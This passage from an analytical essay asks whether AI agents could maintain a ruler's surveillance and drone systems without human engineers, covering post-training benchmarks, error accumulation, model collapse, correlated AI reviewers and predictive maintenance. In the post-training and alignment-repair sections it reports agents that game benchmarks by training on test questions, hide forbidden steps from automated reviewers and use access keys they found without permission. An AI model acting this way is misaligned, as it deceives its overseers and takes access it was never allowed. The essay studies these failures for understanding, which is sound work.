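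Mistakes can also be hard to discover. An army that misses a tank may soon come under fire from it, but when a police camera fails to recognise a wanted person, the failure leaves no record unless officers find the person some other way. False alarms are easier to discover, but only if someone is willing to record them. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are wanted, and the model recognises nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Officers then receive about 1,009 alarms a day, 1,000 of them false. If they check each alarm and record the result, the engineers get about 1,000 useful corrections a day. If they arrest people without checking, or fear punishment for reporting that the system is wrong, the engineers may not notice when the false-alarm rate doubles.

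Even a ruler brutal enough to accept a thousand wrongful stops a day to catch nine people can lower his standards only so far. People have a reason to obey if obedience keeps them out of prison, and that reason weakens as arrests become more random. He would also need far more officers to deal with the false alarms, which undoes some of the benefit of automating surveillance.

How long a police force could go without retraining its recognition models therefore depends on what the ruler uses them for. If he mainly needs to find known opponents from their passport photographs, he might manage for years after the engineers quit. If he needs cameras to judge which crowds are about to turn against him, the model could fail at the first protest that doesn't look like the earlier ones.

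## AI systems that train other AI systems

If machine-learning engineers refused to work for a ruler, he could try giving their job to AI agents. "Training a model" covers three kinds of work: rerunning a fixed procedure on new data, engineering the procedure, and setting the goal. Automation is much further along in some of these than in others.

### Rerunning, engineering and goal-setting

Rerunning means feeding new data into a training program that already works. A script could run every Sunday night to collect the week's labelled drone pictures, train the model on them, score it on a test set and install it if it beats the old version. This is ordinary automation, because the script only follows rules that its author wrote. AI agents can also get unfamiliar research code running. The CORE-Bench benchmark gives them the code and data behind a published paper and asks them to reproduce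 its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark 15 months later.

Engineering is necessary when rerunning the training program no longer produces a good model. Suppose Sunday's model misses most vehicles in snow. The program may be shrinking the pictures so much that white vehicles disappear, or perhaps only 1 percent of the training pictures contain snow. An engineer has to find the cause, choose a remedy and check that the new model hasn't become worse at something else. An agent can make progress on this by trying remedies one after another, because a good test can show which works best.

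Setting the goal means deciding what the model should do and which mistakes are acceptable. Suppose a police force can choose between two face-matching models. In a month, model A finds 95 of 100 wanted people and causes 2,000 wrongful stops, while model B finds 80 and causes 100. Model A finds 15 more people but causes 1,900 more wrongful stops, so it is better only if finding one more wanted person justifies about 127 wrongful stops. No experiment can settle that question. An AI system could propose an answer, but somebody has to adopt it and be responsible for the arrests that follow. A ruler who lets the system decide is still responsible, because he has chosen to enforce its decision.

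### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do the engineering needed to post-train a language model. An agent starts with a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't had the further training (post-training) that makes it a useful assistant. The agent has ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, to raise the model's score on one benchmark, such as competition mathematics. It can use the internet but gets no starter code, training data or human help. The test covers every combination of four small base models and seven benchmarks, 28 in all.

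In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve another model's programming. Its first attempt used about 200,000 examples and ran out of time. With less than four hours left, Claude cut the training data to 20,000 examples, finished the training and fixed an error caused by a missing file. It then trained the model again on 30,000 examples. The model's score rose from zero to 37 percent, and the use of Claude cost $4.62.

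The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent across all combinations. The base models averaged 7.5 percent before any further training, and the versions their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1 percent. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the base models reached 18.1 percent, still without further training, so some of the agents' gains may have come from teaching the models how to format an answer.

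Both sides had an advantage in the comparison with human engineers. The developers used far more computing power, but each agent had a single target, while the developers wanted a model that was good at many things. On a test of calling software tools correctly, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to 89 percent, against 67 percent for the developer's version. But the agent averaged only 31 percent on that test across the four base models, and its results varied so widely from run to run that anyone relying on it would need a good test to tell its successes from its failures.

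Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded. Others found access keys for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. Another AI model checked for cheating, and any run it caught received the base model's score.

Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports separate results for three of the four base models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average from 4.5 to 36.5 percent, closing about four-fifths of the gap with the developer's version, which scored 44.8. These scores can't be compared directly with the 23.2 percent average for four models. The agent beat the developer at tool calling, by 93.5 to 84 percent, but lost at creative writing, by 14 to 49. An agent using Kimi K3 averaged 30.3 percent with the same base model but still failed completely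 at tool calling, scoring zero like the untouched model.

Researchers are also trying to improve the agents themselves. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench scores by giving agents a more structured routine, for example by recording which data they had already tried. RSI-Dojo produces practice tasks that developers can use to train models to do post-training better.

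### Repairing known faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a job closer to maintenance. The agents retrained small language models to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false beliefs or revealing private information. Five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

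The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

How the researchers scored the agents explains part of this success. For each benchmark, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

They then combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes neglect of any one of them. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 percent, but the geometric mean is

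(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4, or 40 percent.

If the third benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero. When agents worked on just one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct contest, but they see it as evidence that agents can search for methods on a scale people can't match, at about $4 an hour against the $150 they paid each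 researcher.

Monitors detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. An agent that retrained a model every week and cheated at the same rate would have a 72 percent chance of cheating at least once in a year. The rate could be very different in another job, and the 2.4 percent excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

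In this experiment, people had already decided which behaviour was a fault, chosen the benchmarks and checked that these measured it properly.

### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no score to optimize. The researchers gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and further credit for computing. The people who wrote the original papers had worked on the same questions for months. They then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

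The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

AI reviewers criticised the agents' drafts over dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, had a similar outcome.

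Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were judging. Even so, the results fit well with those of Chen, Wen and Kirchner. When agents had a score to improve, they could keep trying until something worked, but they settled for bad answers when they had to decide for themselves what counted as good.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

AI companies train models, so their own use of agents is another source of evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research AI performs. Its index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.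 At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find a problem, decide how to solve it, and develop, test and deploy the solution alone.

Anthropic rated 26 percent of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5. The figures come from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for this kind of measurement and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

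OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a similar claim the same month, announcing that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

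OpenAI also reports that someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the intern's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Agents appear to be best at engineering. Researchers now ask one another for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because agents are so good at troubleshooting.

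Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both benefit if investors believe that their research is speeding up. METR has provided a partial check on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR later investigated for 11 weeks with access to internal data, and its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gave a more favourable picture of the company's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the report's main estimate, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but found that people remained in control.

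Staff who used the company's best internal model believed that it made them about 12 times as productive. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap between them is a good reason not to treat workers' estimates as a measure of progress. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

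### Updating a recognition model without a trusted test

A ruler doesn't need frontier research to keep his drones working. The drones' recognition models can be small, the training methods are well known, and an agent can start from the old model. Agents that can recover from a failed training run and repair known faults could probably do much of this engineering already. The evidence is indirect, because PostTrainBench and the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner used language models rather than recognition models.

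It is harder to know whether an update has worked. In both studies, the agents improved models against tests that people had prepared. When an opponent changes tactics, such a test can quickly become useless. Suppose an army starts covering its trucks with netting, and last month's test pictures show no netting. An agent could raise the model's score on those pictures from 90 to 95 percent while the drones missed nearly every truck in the field. Training more versions wouldn't help, because the agent would judge them all by the same pictures.

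A small test set also makes luck look like progress. If a model is 80 percent accurate, its score on 400 pictures will typically be off by about 2 percentage points. If an agent trains 150 equally good versions and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 85 percent by chance. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller. A second test set that the agent never sees exposes this, but it also has to be up to date.

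A fresh test can take little work. Measuring an accuracy of about 80 percent to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, requires roughly 1,540 labelled pictures. One person could label them in 13 hours, at 30 seconds a picture. A ruler could therefore replace most of his engineers and keep a few people who know what the enemy's trucks currently look like. For rare events, such as a protest turning violent, finding enough pictures is harder than labelling them.

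Machines could supply some of the answers. Radar may confirm that a shape under netting is a vehicle, and a fingerprint scanner can check whether the man the police stopped is the one they wanted. A second recognition model is less useful if it learned from the same old pictures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar danger in safety research, where automated work that is hard to supervise could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

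No sensor can measure whether a crowd is "dangerous" in the sense a ruler means. Whoever labels the test pictures defines "dangerous", and the agent will then train the model to match those labels. If the ruler also leaves the labelling to an AI system, that system sets the goal and decides which crowds his police will treat as enemies.

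## Errors that accumulate when no person reviews the work

When an AI system labels its own test pictures, its mistakes may go unnoticed, and later versions can learn from them. Errors accumulate when a system makes them faster than anyone or anything corrects them. Suppose AI agents enter ten new errors a week into a police database. If reviewers find and correct a fifth of the existing errors every week, the number levels off at about 50. Without review, the database would contain 520 errors after a year.

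Errors can build up when agents copy each other's mistakes. For example, one agent may enter the wrong date of birth for a wanted man, and others may then copy it into arrest orders. Training a model on its own outputs also passes one version's errors to the next. Errors can go uncorrected, too, when a check no longer measures what matters, as when agents treat a repair as finished because the alarm is silent, although the alarm has broken.

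### Mistakes that later steps inherit

The arithmetic of hidden regressions in code applies to any long job. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how many steps a system can take before the chance of a flawless run falls to *s*, if it gets each step right with the same probability *p*:

steps = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693.

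Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. On every turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained at least one mistake. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes, and this was true of larger models too.

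In models trained to reason before answering, accuracy on the hundredth turn held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test of how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80 percent success, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. But even when an old mistake doesn't cause new ones, the model can still carry it forward in the total.

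More realistic work gave worse results. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields and then reverse each edit. For example, a model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. Perfect work would restore the original, so any difference was damage. After ten edits and ten reversals, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted 25 percent of the content on average.

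About 80 percent of the damage came from round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 percentage points, and between 38 and 55 percent of the three leading models' runs included at least one such drop. Weaker models mainly deleted material, while the leading models mainly changed it, which is harder to notice. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 percent. The four models tested with basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code did slightly worse with the tools than without them.

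Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. A drone's software might therefore survive a long chain of automated edits better than the lists of suspects and spare parts that go with it. The test probably overstates the danger to a proper database, where an agent can change one record without rewriting the rest. The models also date from March 2026 or earlier, and scores have risen quickly, from 15 percent for GPT-4o to 72 percent for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months later.

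Each edit in this experiment started from the latest version of the document, and nothing compared that version with the original. A system that kept the original could have found much of the damage.

### Models trained on their own outputs

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes what can happen when each generation of a model learns from data the previous one produced. In early "model collapse", the model loses information about rare cases. By late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

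The simplest example is a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. A model learns the mean and variance (a measure of spread) of some real measurements, then produces *n* new numbers from that curve. The next model sees only those numbers, fits its own curve and produces another *n*. A finite sample tends to look slightly narrower than the curve it came from, because its values lie closer to their own average than to the true one. If each model estimates variance as the average squared distance from the sample's mean, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*n* per generation. With 100 numbers and 100 generations, the share that remains is

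(1 − 1/100)^100 = 0.37, or 37 percent.

With 10,000 numbers per generation, 99 percent would remain.

Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, and Shumailov and colleagues do so in their proof. The average variance over many runs then stays constant, but only because a few runs with very wide curves keep it up. The variance in each run still eventually shrinks to zero. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to *n*, so collapse can be very slow when each generation has plenty of data.

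Rare cases disappear much sooner than common ones. Suppose a dataset contains five examples of some kind of event, and each generation of a model learns how common each kind is from a sample of the previous generation's output that is as large as the original dataset. By the formula of Suresh and colleagues, that kind has about a 42 percent chance of vanishing within ten generations, compared with about 0.02 percent if the dataset had contained 50 examples. This matters to a ruler who relies on such a model, because riots and mutinies are rare and therefore likely to be lost early.

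Shumailov and colleagues also found that a small language model collapsed when they repeatedly retrained it on its own text. The fifth-generation model, when prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance fell only slightly when they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round.

The main reply to fears of collapse starts from that last result. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out that developers usually keep their old data. The researchers trained successive language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, errors increased. When they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories, errors stayed level or fell.

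A simple linear model helps explain why. If new data replace old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the hundredth has 100 times as much as the first. If the data accumulate, each generation's output is a shrinking part of the whole, and generation *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The total

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never reaches 1.65, however many generations follow. Simply producing more artificial data without keeping the originals doesn't give this protection. The result was also less tidy for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its errors kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

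Work since 2025 has qualified the reply without overturning it. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and biased selection of examples can speed up collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse by filtering the synthetic data. But over time the trained model moves towards the verifier's judgements, and unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse.

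*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. Collapse is less alarming for a state that has archived its original data, because the state can train a new model on that data.

A camera network is unlikely to suffer full model collapse, because its cameras keep supplying real pictures and only the labels would come from the model. Original data can stop the model from losing what it learned about past conditions, but when conditions change, as when an army starts covering its trucks with netting, the model still needs new labels from outside the system.

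### When the reviewer is another AI system

A ruler who dismissed his human reviewers would probably replace them with AI. As with automated tests, how much this helps depends on the share of errors the reviewer misses. If the AI making the changes introduces errors in 50 of every 1,000, an independent reviewer that misses 10 percent of them lets 5 through. If the reviewer is a copy of that AI and misses 80 percent, it lets 40 through.

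Models vary widely in how well they catch their own errors. *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested 11 models on converting short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing the whole number 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so a converted program can run without crashing but silently return different answers. Each model then judged whether its converted code behaved like the original, without being told who had written the code. The models approved 83 of their 262 silent errors on the main group of programs, or 32 percent. Some models caught all of their errors, but one caught none. It correctly explained that the two versions divide differently, then concluded that the program's behaviour had not changed.

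Most of these models were old or small, but high prices and greater capability did not reliably go with fewer errors, so a ruler would have to measure each reviewer separately. A reviewer must also accept correct work, since one that rejected everything would catch every error. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often find faults in correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make this worse. Without people in the system, a false rejection could block a repair that the drones urgently need.

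Part of the problem may be that models treat their own work differently. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct errors in text from someone else but leave the same errors in their own answers. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average of 64.5 percent for this "blind spot" across 14 models that did not reason before answering. Reviewing the work in a fresh session, where it isn't presented as the model's own, should reduce this effect, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

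Using a different model as a reviewer might provide some independence. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 43 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57 percent. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was small and run by a single researcher. Even the mixed pair missed 43 percent of the errors, far more than the 10 percent the hypothetical independent reviewer would miss.

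### Why different models make the same mistakes

Companies train their models on overlapping data with similar methods, so a model from one company may miss the errors of a model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for another good model to catch.

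Adding more reviewers helps surprisingly little. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of reviewers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives

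9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items. When they all agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. At that correlation, even a panel of a thousand would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. People disagree about many of the sentences used, so the correlation could be lower on clearer questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that another panel, of ten judges, was worth about 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, wording or training seed (the random starting point of training) did not eliminate shared errors.

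People also share errors, though less than models do. Kohli estimates that human annotators judging the same items provide 5.8 effective votes, which is more than the models provide but well short of full independence. A human reviewer is therefore better than an AI one partly because a person tends to make different mistakes from the system under review, so even a careless person can catch something that every model overlooks.

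Diverse AI systems can still be useful, but their failures may not be independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers working separately would make independent mistakes. They asked 27 people to write the same program, which decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if the mistakes were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They ran 48 versions, written by different agents in three programming languages, on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

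When three versions of the program voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and 68 percent of the possible trios had no failures. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Adding more versions won't reliably solve that problem, because somebody has to decide what the instructions mean. Relying on a vote is risky in a program that launches missiles, since versions that misread the same sentence can agree on a wrong answer.

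### What an outside check can restore

Comparing a new program's behaviour with the old one's avoids some shared mistakes because it doesn't rely on a model's assessment. In the study by Reddy and colleagues, these tests exposed the errors that the models had approved.

Physical results can also expose mistakes that every model shares. If nine models agree that a drone can fly for 40 minutes but its battery dies after 30, all nine are wrong. However, this evidence may come only after the drone has crashed, and it tests only claims that physical results can confirm or refute. A safe landing is evidence that the landing software works, but it doesn't show whether the drone followed the right person.

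Without outside evidence, the system may judge one model by another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were mistaken. A system that used such a judge to approve its updates could reject an improvement and keep a model that repeated the judge's mistakes, so its reported accuracy might rise even as its real accuracy fell.

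### Drift in aims

A system can also become very good at something its ruler doesn't want. Suppose he orders it to prevent disorder and scores it by the number of quiet days. Detaining more people may improve the score, so each new version detains a few more. If every weekly retraining increases the number of people it flags for detention by 2 percent, it flags 2.8 times as many after a year. A reviewer that compares each version only with the one before would find 52 small changes. Comparing the latest version with the first would reveal the total increase, but someone would still have to decide whether the ruler wanted it.

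There is much less evidence on this kind of drift than on accuracy. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) summarises earlier work arguing that repeatedly training a model on artificial data, without explicit verification, amplifies its biases and its misalignment, the gap between its aims and those its developers intended. The finding that models move towards their verifier's beliefs suggests one way this could happen. If the ruler lets an AI reviewer select the training data, and its idea of loyalty or danger differs slightly from his, successive versions may come to share the reviewer's idea.

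A system could also start acting beyond its orders without any retraining. In 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority. A ruler who relies on armed machines has more reason than most to want to know when this happens.

### The ruler's dilemma over review

A ruler who keeps human reviewers still depends on people who might refuse to approve an update, or approve a harmful one. But if he removes them, he loses a check on whether the system still obeys him, and he might then learn of a problem only from another AI system with the same fault or from how the drones behave.

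He can personally test some of the drones' obedience by ordering them to land. But a successful landing is weak evidence of how they would respond to an order he can't safely rehearse, such as firing on his own generals.

Reviewing a random sample of changes would reduce the number of people the ruler needs. If 1 percent of changes are faulty, checking about 300 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty change. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 50 hours. They would reveal a general decline in quality but would probably miss a rare, serious fault. If one change in 10,000 lets the drones ignore the ruler, a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it.

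A ruler could freeze the software that controls whose orders his drones accept, so that updates can't alter it, though this would also leave old security holes open. He could also require human review of any change to it. The review might take only a handful of people, but they would be the people best placed to make the drones obey someone else.

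## Predicting hardware failures before they happen

Even if AI could maintain a drone force's software and models without human review, the drones' motors, bearings and batteries would still wear out. Software can also forecast which parts are about to fail. This tells mechanics what to replace and when, so a force may need fewer mechanics.

### Four ways to time a repair

Mechanics can decide in several ways when to replace a bearing in a drone's motor. Under reactive maintenance, also called "run to failure", they wait until it breaks. They get the whole life out of every bearing, but the drone may crash. Under preventive maintenance, they replace the bearing on a schedule, perhaps every 500 flight hours, whatever its condition. Under condition-based maintenance, they measure its vibration and replace it when the reading passes a limit. Predictive maintenance adds an estimate of when the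 bearing will fail, so that they can order a spare and choose a convenient day.

Scheduled maintenance prevents failures only in parts that become more likely to fail as they age. The drones in the earlier fleet example failed at a constant rate, so replacing their old motors on a schedule would not have reduced failures. Schedules can also cause unnecessary work. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), Army pilots often round up the flight hours they record to meet training requirements, which can lead mechanics to service helicopters too early.

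One machine can combine all these methods. On an aircraft, for example, a cheap lamp can run until it fails, but a gearbox that keeps the aircraft in the air is worth monitoring with sensors to predict when it will fail.

### From a vibration reading to a forecast

A sensor on a motor may record vibration thousands of times a second. Software reduces the recording to a few numbers, such as the strength of the vibration at the frequency a cracked bearing would produce. It then combines these numbers into a health indicator, a score that should change steadily as the part wears.

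Suppose a new bearing vibrates at 2 millimetres per second and engineers consider it unsafe at 10. A simple indicator is the share of that range the bearing has used up:

wear = (current vibration − vibration when new) ÷ (limit − vibration when new)

A bearing that now vibrates at 6 millimetres per second has a wear score of 50 percent.

The bearing's remaining useful life is the operating time left before it stops performing acceptably, which here means when its vibration reaches 10. If the vibration keeps rising by 0.4 every 10 flight hours, the bearing has 100 hours left. But damage often speeds up further damage. If the vibration is rising just as fast now but grows by a constant percentage, it will reach the limit in about 77 hours. A useful forecast therefore gives a range, and a cautious mechanic plans for the early end.

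To learn which curve is right, the software needs records of earlier bearings that failed. There may be very few, because failures are rare and good maintenance makes them rarer. When mechanics replace a working bearing at 500 hours, they learn only that it could last at least that long. A fleet that has ten failures a month from five causes supplies about two examples of each cause a month. A new type of drone has no history. Engineers can run parts to failure on a test bench, but the bench may not reproduce desert dust or rough landings. Other failures give no warning, such as when someone throws a stone into a propeller.

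### When false alarms are worth acting on

Suppose 10 of a fleet's 1,000 motors will fail this month. A model that never predicted a failure would be right about 99 percent of the motors and completely useless. A better detector catches 90 percent of the failing motors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 990 × 0.05 = about 50

Only 9 of the 59 alarms, or 15 percent, are right, because there are 99 healthy motors for every failing one. Catching all ten failures would raise this share to only 17 percent. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise it to 48 percent.

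Acting on the alarms can still save money. Replacing all 59 motors at $1,000 each costs $59,000 and prevents nine failures, so it is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about $6,600. If each failure would destroy a $50,000 drone, the replacements save $391,000. If a failure only stops a camera from turning and costs $3,000 to fix, ignoring the alarms is cheaper.

The result can be different for labour. Suppose a planned replacement takes two hours and an emergency repair takes eight. Without the detector, ten failures take 80 hours. With it, the mechanics spend 118 hours replacing the flagged motors and another eight on the one failure it missed. The detector saves nine drones but increases the mechanics' work by more than half. If the mechanics first inspect each flagged motor for half an hour, and can reliably recognise the healthy ones, the total falls to about 56 hours, so the labour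 saving in this example depends on the inspection.

False alarms can also make people ignore true ones. GAO reports that in the Navy's first demonstration of predictive maintenance aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the alerts, partly because the algorithms were wrong. The crew acted on alerts more often in a second demonstration, after the Navy had corrected the algorithms and coached the sailors.

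### The US military's record since 2002

The US Department of Defense (DoD) issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) found that the armed services had not fully adopted predictive maintenance for any weapon system. Full adoption meant regularly replacing parts based on forecasts, and not only in tests and pilot programmes. In December 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) repeated that finding and concluded that the services had made limited progress until recently. GAO did not examine uncrewed weapons, so its findings apply only indirectly to armed drones.

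The DoD Inspector General reported that mechanics were reluctant to remove a part that still worked, and that the supply system had no standard code for such a part. Records were often incomplete or inaccurate. The services also lacked data analysts who understood the forecasts, and had to compete with private companies to hire them. Predictive maintenance had therefore created new jobs, though AI could probably take over much of this analysis.

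The services did report some successes. Sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. The effects on labour varied enormously:

- The Marine Corps reported that maintenance hours for its amphibious assault vehicles fell by 69 percent after 18 months.
- An Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year, or about three full-time jobs, by adjusting the schedule for routine tasks such as oil changes.
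- The Army said that predictive maintenance on its Black Hawk helicopters had avoided $215 million in costs over six years, but had freed only 5,324 maintenance hours for other work. That is less than half of one full-time job.

The services reported all these figures themselves. GAO found that they generally had no measures designed to show whether predictive maintenance had caused the improvements.

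By January 2026, the services had carried out nine of the 16 recommendations in GAO's report. Each service now had an office responsible for predictive maintenance, and the Navy had completed all four recommendations about its own ships and aircraft. Six of the seven open recommendations were for the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measures of success or monitor results. More than three years after the report, those services still had not shown GAO a way to tell how well their forecasts worked. The Army expected its first regular predictive maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027.

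Commercial operators claim clearer benefits. Industry sources told GAO that predictive maintenance had reduced roadside truck breakdowns by 20 percent, and one company estimated a 30 to 50 percent reduction in disruptions to airline operations. These self-reported figures don't include labour hours.

One airline claimed that more than 95 percent of its alerts were valid. If failures were as rare as in the motor example, a detector that caught 90 percent of them could reach that figure only by wrongly flagging no more than about one healthy part in 2,000. The airline may be monitoring parts that fail more often, or it may count an alert as valid whenever mechanics find something worth fixing.

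### Fewer mechanics at once

Good forecasts can reduce the number of mechanics a base needs at one time. Suppose an average of two motors fail each day, at random, and each replacement takes one mechanic a full day. On about 19 days a year, five or more motors will fail, and the base will need at least five mechanics to replace them all that day. If forecasts let the base spread the work evenly, two mechanics are enough. But they still have to replace about 730 motors a year, and more if some alarms are false.

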